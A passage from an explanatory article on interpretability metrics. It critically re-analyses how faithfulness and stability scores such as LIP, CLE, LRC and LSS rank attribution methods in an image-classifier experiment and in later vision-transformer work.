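times the original's average infidelity around x. C₁ is small if the model's response to a perturbation hardly differs between nearby inputs, compared with the errors that the nearby explanations make at x. C₂ is at most 1, and it is small if those errors point in different directions and cancel in the average. Yeh and colleagues state the theorem for C₁ up to 1/√2, but the factor is positive only if C₁ is below 1/4. To guarantee an improvement it must also be below 1. With C₁ = 0.04, for instance, C₂ can't exceed 0.6. Even then the comparison is with the average infidelity nearby, which they take to be close to the infidelity at x. In plain words, smoothing helps if the explanation fluctuates much more than the model does.

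The kinked function shows the pattern on a small scale. The explained input is again −0.02, and the neighbours are uniform within 0.1.

| Gradient averaged over | Slope at x | Max-sensitivity within 0.1 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| x only | 0 | 10 | 0.085 |
| Inputs within 0.1 | 4 | 5 | 0.045 |
| Inputs within 1 | 4.9 | 0.5 | 0.050 |

Moderate smoothing improves both stability and error. With more smoothing, stability keeps improving but the error rises again. For a quadratic model, smoothing has no effect, because the average of the gradients around x equals the gradient at x.

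Yeh and colleagues found the same pattern on handwritten digits. As they widened the smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0, max-sensitivity kept falling, while infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose. At a radius of 0.2, smoothing cut the gradient's max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity by more than half, to 1.84. For Integrated Gradients, max-sensitivity fell from 0.77 to 0.22 and infidelity fell by 45%, to 1.52. Smoothing helped less on photographs. On CIFAR-10, the gradient's max-sensitivity stayed at 1.15 and its infidelity fell by only 13%.

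These infidelities come from large perturbations, for which the gradient at x was not the best attribution, so smoothing could improve on it. Smoothing could make the attribution worse for a user who cares about very small changes. For the kinked function, the best slope within 0.01 of x is 0, and smoothing moves the slope away from 0.

The experiment on digits also shows why stability can't be used to choose the amount of smoothing. Choosing the radius by max-sensitivity would always lead to the widest one. The most stable explanation also wasn't the most faithful. The attribution optimised for those perturbations had a max-sensitivity of 0.35, worse than SmoothGrad's 0.23, but its infidelity was less than a third of SmoothGrad's.

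Extreme instability is still a useful warning. Yeh and colleagues prove that if an explanation's predictions vary much more between nearby inputs than the model's output does, the explanation must have high infidelity at some input in the region. This result depends on comparing the explanation's variation with the model's, which neither LIP nor max-sensitivity does.

### Where reviews place these metrics

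Dembinsky and colleagues group LIP, max-sensitivity, RIS, RRS and ROS under neighbourhood continuity, which draws on 19 publications. They classify the group as measuring only continuity, which they list separately from fidelity, and include it among the metrics that can give misleading results. Other reviews they compare use the categories stability or robustness instead. According to the online version of the catalogue, hosted by the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), these metrics differ mainly in what counts as a similar input. Some require inputs to have the same predicted class, others require similar logits, and some divide by the distance between inputs or between internal activations.

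The grouping makes metrics easy to find, but it mixes scores that do not use the model's response with scores that divide by it, and the two kinds can give conflicting results for the same explanation. The entry does not cite LSS. Despite its name, LSS belongs with fidelity metrics such as CLE and infidelity because of the trapezoid identity, so an evaluator who reports CLE for correctness and LSS for stability measures correctness twice.

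## The image-classifier experiment that compared raw and corrected metrics

Xu-Darme and colleagues compared LRC and LSS with the metrics these were meant to improve. They used photographs from Salicon, a dataset that records where people look in each image, because they needed the gaze records to score plausibility. They fine-tuned a ResNet50, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, on 10,000 Salicon photographs, then explained its predictions for 50 test photographs. For each test photograph, they drew 50 neighbours by uniform sampling and another 50 by adversarial sampling. The output g was the network's raw score for the class with the highest predicted probability.

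Besides gradients, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, the experiment included three other real methods. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that drops negative signals as they pass back through the network. FEM marks the regions where the network's internal activations are unusually strong, and ML-FEM does this at several layers. Both give the same map whichever class the user asks about.

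They also added two trivial maps that ignore the photograph, so any sound metric should score both poorly. Fake-CAM is 1 almost everywhere and 0 in the top-left corner, and the centre-biased map is a bright patch in the middle.

The table gives the average scores over the 50 photographs, with uniform sampling first and adversarial sampling second. Lower is better throughout.

| Explanation | CLE | LRC | LIP | LSS |
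|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.00 / 0.11 | 0.00 / 0.07 | 0.64 / 10.51 | 0.00 / 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.00 / 0.11 | 0.00 / 0.07 | 0.90 / 8.99 | 0.00 / 0.24 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.00 / 0.15 | 0.00 / 0.10 | 2.99 / 38.77 | 0.00 / 0.59 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.00 / 0.15 | 0.00 / 0.10 | 0.01 / 1.79 | 0.00 / 0.59 |
| ML-FEM | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.03 / 0.11 | 1.86 / 8.20 | 0.09 / 0.63 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.05 / 0.18 | 0.05 / 0.13 | 9.05 / 26.35 | 0.21 / 1.29 |
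| FEM | 0.18 / 0.30 | 0.18 / 0.24 | 6.43 / 58.38 | 0.59 / 1.30 |
| Centre-biased map | 0.18 / 0.31 | 0.18 / 0.25 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.61 / 1.42 |
| Fake-CAM | 1.55 / 0.68 | 1.55 / 0.57 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 3.70 / 3.18 |

LIP gives both trivial maps a perfect score because they never change. LSS ranks them in the last two places under both kinds of sampling. Xu-Darme and colleagues conclude that trivial methods score well on LIP but not on LSS, and that gradients and Integrated Gradients do best on most measures of correctness. Both conclusions fit the table, but they leave out a third trivial map, the empty one.

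### How an empty map would have scored

The experiment didn't include the empty map, but we can estimate its scores from two rows of the table. SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM produce very different maps, yet under adversarial sampling their CLE, LRC and LSS match to two decimal places, as do the standard deviations across photographs (0.19, 0.11 and 0.69). This is most likely because both maps predict almost no change at these neighbours, so the error is the model's actual output change. If so, the empty map would have a CLE of about 0.15 and an LSS of about 0.59.

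Xu-Darme and colleagues remark on the similarity of the two methods but don't explain it. Their maps are not alike, since SmoothGrad had the best result of all the methods in the deletion test (3.81) and Grad-CAM had one of the worst (13.94).

SmoothGrad's failure to predict such small changes is unsurprising. The experiment used a noise level of 0.2. If that means a fifth of the pixel range, as is usual for SmoothGrad, the noisy copies lie about 90 times as far from the photograph as the neighbours do. SmoothGrad then averages the network's slope over a far larger region than the metric tests.

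By this estimate, only gradients and Integrated Gradients beat the empty map under adversarial sampling. Even the gradient's average error was about three quarters of the average output change, which is poor for a method that gives the exact slopes at x. The network may curve strongly along the adversarial path. Mismatched units could also explain the error. ImageNet networks usually rescale pixel values before the first layer, so the scores would be too small if the software took the gradient after that step.

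Under uniform sampling the output hardly changes. If adversarial neighbours change it by 0.15 at roughly half the distance, a random step should change it by only about 0.0006, because a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient. The empty map's CLE would appear in the table as 0.00, the same as the four best methods. Its LRC and LSS would probably appear as 0.00 too, and its LIP is exactly 0. So an empty map would have scored well on all four metrics under uniform sampling, including the two corrected ones.

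### Scores that measure the size of the map

Fake-CAM and the centre-biased map fail because their numbers are large. When the output barely changes, the error at a neighbour is close to |s·d|, the change that the map predicts. For random displacements in p dimensions, its average is approximately

$$0.8\,\frac{\|s\|\,\|d\|}{\sqrt p},$$

which depends on the length of the attribution vector but not on which pixels have the high scores. Dividing every value in Fake-CAM by 1,000 would bring its uniform CLE down from 1.55 to about 0.002, which would again appear as 0.00.

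Grad-CAM benefits from this. Its uniform CLE is below 0.005 and the centre-biased map's is at least 0.175, so Grad-CAM's attribution vectors must have been at least 35 times shorter on average. Software often rescales heat maps so that the highest value is 1, as it is in the centre-biased map. If Xu-Darme and colleagues had rescaled Grad-CAM's maps this way, the method would probably have scored about as badly as FEM.

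The choice of pixel units matters for the same reason. The paper gives distances on the 0-to-255 scale, but the centre-biased map's results show that the scores must have been computed on a different scale. Because this map never changes, the numerator of LSS at each neighbour is the same error that CLE averages. The largest of 50 errors is between one and 50 times their average, so with a CLE of 0.18 and an LSS of 0.61, the distance must be between about 0.3 and 15. Pixel values between 0 and 1 would fit, since they make the distance a little over 1. On the 0-to-255 scale, the map's predicted changes would have been 255 times as large, and its uniform CLE would have been about 46.

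Fitting a scale factor, as Yeh and colleagues did for infidelity, would have removed the dependence on size and units. It would also have shown whether Grad-CAM's pattern carries any information about small changes, which can't be determined from the published scores.

### Whether the correction was active

The CLE and LRC rows for uniform sampling are identical for all nine maps, including the standard deviations, so LRC's divisor, the output change plus η², must have been close to 1. Fake-CAM gives the tightest limit, because both of its scores round to 1.55 only if the typical divisor is between 0.994 and 1.006. η² must therefore have been about 1, since the output change could produce such a divisor on its own only if it were almost exactly 1 at practically every random neighbour.

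This is an inference from the table, because the paper gives no value for η and the abstract of the first author's thesis, Xu-Darme (2023), *Algorithms and evaluation metrics for improving trust in machine learning*, doesn't mention it. Identical rows could also come from a copying mistake, but the adversarial scores also suggest that η² = 1. If η² were tiny, a map that predicts almost no change would have an LRC close to 1, but SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM have 0.10. Dividing each map's CLE by its LRC gives typical divisors between about 1.2 and 1.6, as expected from η² = 1 plus output changes of a few tenths.

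An η² of 1 is more than a thousand times the estimated output change under uniform sampling, so the correction had no effect there. Under adversarial sampling, it reduced the scores most for photographs on which the output changed a lot. But the order of the nine maps is the same under CLE and LRC, apart from ties in the rounded values. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well relative correctness works as an idea. A much smaller η² could have separated the gradient from an empty map under uniform sampling, but it would also have allowed the very large ratios that occur where the effects of different pixels cancel.

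### Agreement between the metrics

Xu-Darme and colleagues tested whether the metrics agree by computing rank correlations between them across the seven real methods, using uniform sampling. CLE correlates at 1.00 with both LRC and LSS, and LIP correlates at 0.82 with LSS.

The first of these follows from an inactive correction. The second occurs partly because LSS measures correctness, by the trapezoid identity, and so should resemble CLE. Also, if the output barely changes, both metrics depend mostly on the length of the attribution vector, so they almost automatically rank the methods in the same order. Four of the seven methods have a CLE of 0.00 in the table, so part of the perfect agreement concerns differences too small to appear there.

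Xu-Darme and colleagues say that LSS seems to bridge the gap between LIP and correctness metrics, because its average correlation with the six correctness metrics is 0.73, compared with 0.49 for LIP. But two of the six, CLE and LRC, gave the same ranking as LSS. On the other four, which are deletion and masking tests, LSS still averages 0.59 and LIP 0.33. CLE also averages 0.59 on those four, so LSS added no information beyond CLE on these photographs.

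LIP and LSS agree less under adversarial sampling. The paper doesn't report their correlation in this setting, but the rounded averages in the table give about 0.45. One reason is that SmoothGrad has the second-worst LIP of the seven real methods but ties for third-best LSS.

CLE agreed less with the older correctness tests. It correlated at 0.43 with the deletion test and 0.57 with Average Drop, which multiplies the photograph by its map and measures how far the output falls. With seven methods, a correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, so neither differs clearly from zero. Average Drop also has a weakness, in that Fake-CAM gets a perfect 0.00 by leaving the photograph nearly unchanged.

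Neither plausibility measure had a significant positive correlation with any measure of correctness or stability. ML-FEM matched the gaze maps best, with a correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.20 for gradients. The centre-biased map scored 0.35, better than five of the seven real methods, presumably because people tend to look at the middle of a photograph. SmoothGrad comes second on both plausibility measures in Xu-Darme and colleagues' table, although they write that ML-FEM and FEM match human gaze best.

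### Uniform against adversarial neighbours

A metric that ranks methods differently whenever the sampling changes isn't much use for choosing between them. Xu-Darme and colleagues therefore measured each metric's consistency, which is the correlation between its seven average scores under uniform sampling and its seven under adversarial sampling. FEM has by far the worst CLE and LRC among the real methods and can dominate a correlation over seven points, so the last column gives the correlation without it. Those values are approximate because they are calculated from the rounded averages.

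| Metric | Published consistency | Without FEM |
|---|---|---|
| CLE | 0.954 | 0.77 |
| LRC | 0.972 | 0.82 |
| LIP | 0.678 | 0.61 |
| LSS | 0.832 | 0.91 |

The paper describes the gain from CLE to LRC as marginal and the gain from LIP to LSS as significant. The second gain is larger, and it grows when FEM is left out, but seven methods are too few to establish either gain. A rough 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 0.97 for LSS and from −0.15 to 0.95 for LIP. The high consistency of CLE and LRC also depends a good deal on FEM.

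High consistency doesn't always make a metric better, either. A metric that measured only the length of the attribution vector would be very consistent. Scores also depend on how far the neighbours are from the photograph. Fake-CAM's CLE improves from 1.55 to 0.68 under adversarial sampling, which was supposed to be harder, possibly because adversarial neighbours lie closer to the photograph.

### One network and no answer key

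These results come from one network and 50 photographs, and the scores vary a lot between photographs. The gradient's adversarial CLE is 0.11 with a standard deviation of 0.16, and Grad-CAM's is 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.19. The standard error of each average is about 0.025, so the gap of 0.04 could be chance. Comparing the two methods on each photograph would be more reliable, but the paper reports only averages. It cites a 2023 paper by Zhukov, Benois-Pineau and Giot for further results with Gaussian noise.

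Other networks could produce different rankings. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared three networks that classify chest X-rays. They measured stability differently from LIP, by how much each network's heat maps overlapped before and after fine-tuning. With LayerCAM maps, InceptionV3 was the most stable (an overlap of 0.777, against 0.699 for DenseNet201). With Grad-CAM++ maps, DenseNet201 was the most stable (0.690, against 0.643 for InceptionV3). ResNet50V2 came last both times, so they overstate the change when they call it a complete reversal. The swap at the top is still a good reason not to generalise from a single ResNet50.

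Nobody knows the correct attribution scores for a photograph, so when two metrics disagree, the experiment can't show which is right, except on the trivial maps. Xu-Darme and colleagues acknowledge this, and ask how anyone could choose the best metric without a formal definition of a correct or stable explanation. In his thesis, Xu-Darme argues that every explanation is a compromise because correctness, stability and plausibility reflect conflicting expectations. He argues that correctness should come first.

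Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* that measuring fidelity on synthetic neighbours merely encodes one choice of sensitivity analysis, and that a metric shouldn't share the assumptions of the explainers it evaluates. The Salicon result is open to this objection because the adversarial neighbours follow the gradient, and the gradient then scores well on them. Rawal and colleagues would instead measure how well the top-scored features, taken from real data, predict the model's output. But a feature that the model ignores can score well on this measure if it closely tracks one that the model uses. For scores that users read as slopes, changing the input remains the more direct test, and the circularity is mostly a reason to vary the directions in which the evaluator changes it.

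### Later use

*There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) later applied LIP and LSS to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how much weight to give the other patches when processing each one. The paper uses the two metrics to score seven explanation methods on photographs of Mexican buildings.

| Explanation | LIP | LSS |
|---|---|---|
| RFEM | 1.76 | 0.0019 |
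| Attention Rollout | 2.34 | 0.0019 |
| RFEM-Class | 3.59 | 0.0019 |
| SAW | 3.79 | 0.0019 |
| AttnLRP | 6.11 | 0.0021 |
| Grad-CAM | 6.22 | 0.005 |
| Gradient × Relevance | 13.51 | 0.002 |

RFEM and RFEM-Class are the paper's own methods, which filter attention maps to remove weak signals. LIP separates the seven methods clearly, but four of them have the same LSS to four decimals. This looks like the tie between SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM on Salicon. If the maps predict almost no change, LSS measures only how much the transformer's output moves, and an empty map would again score as well as the best one. Ayyar and colleagues mark RFEM as the best on LSS, but the printed values don't support ranking any single method first. They tested correctness with insertion, deletion and masking, not CLE or LRC.

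*HiLRP* (2026), which also explains vision transformers, reports a similar problem with a different common metric, Faithfulness Correlation. Masking a high-scoring region barely changed the predictions of the robust networks it tested, so the metric could not distinguish good methods from bad ones.

LRC and LSS have been little used. *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics* lists the metrics in Quantus, a toolkit for evaluating explanations. Its faithfulness and robustness lists include infidelity, a version of LIP, max-sensitivity and the three relative stability metrics of Agarwal and colleagues, but neither LRC nor LSS. Only the transformer paper appears to have used LSS since, and no later work seems to have used LRC. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the Salicon experiment or tried either corrected metric on a language model.
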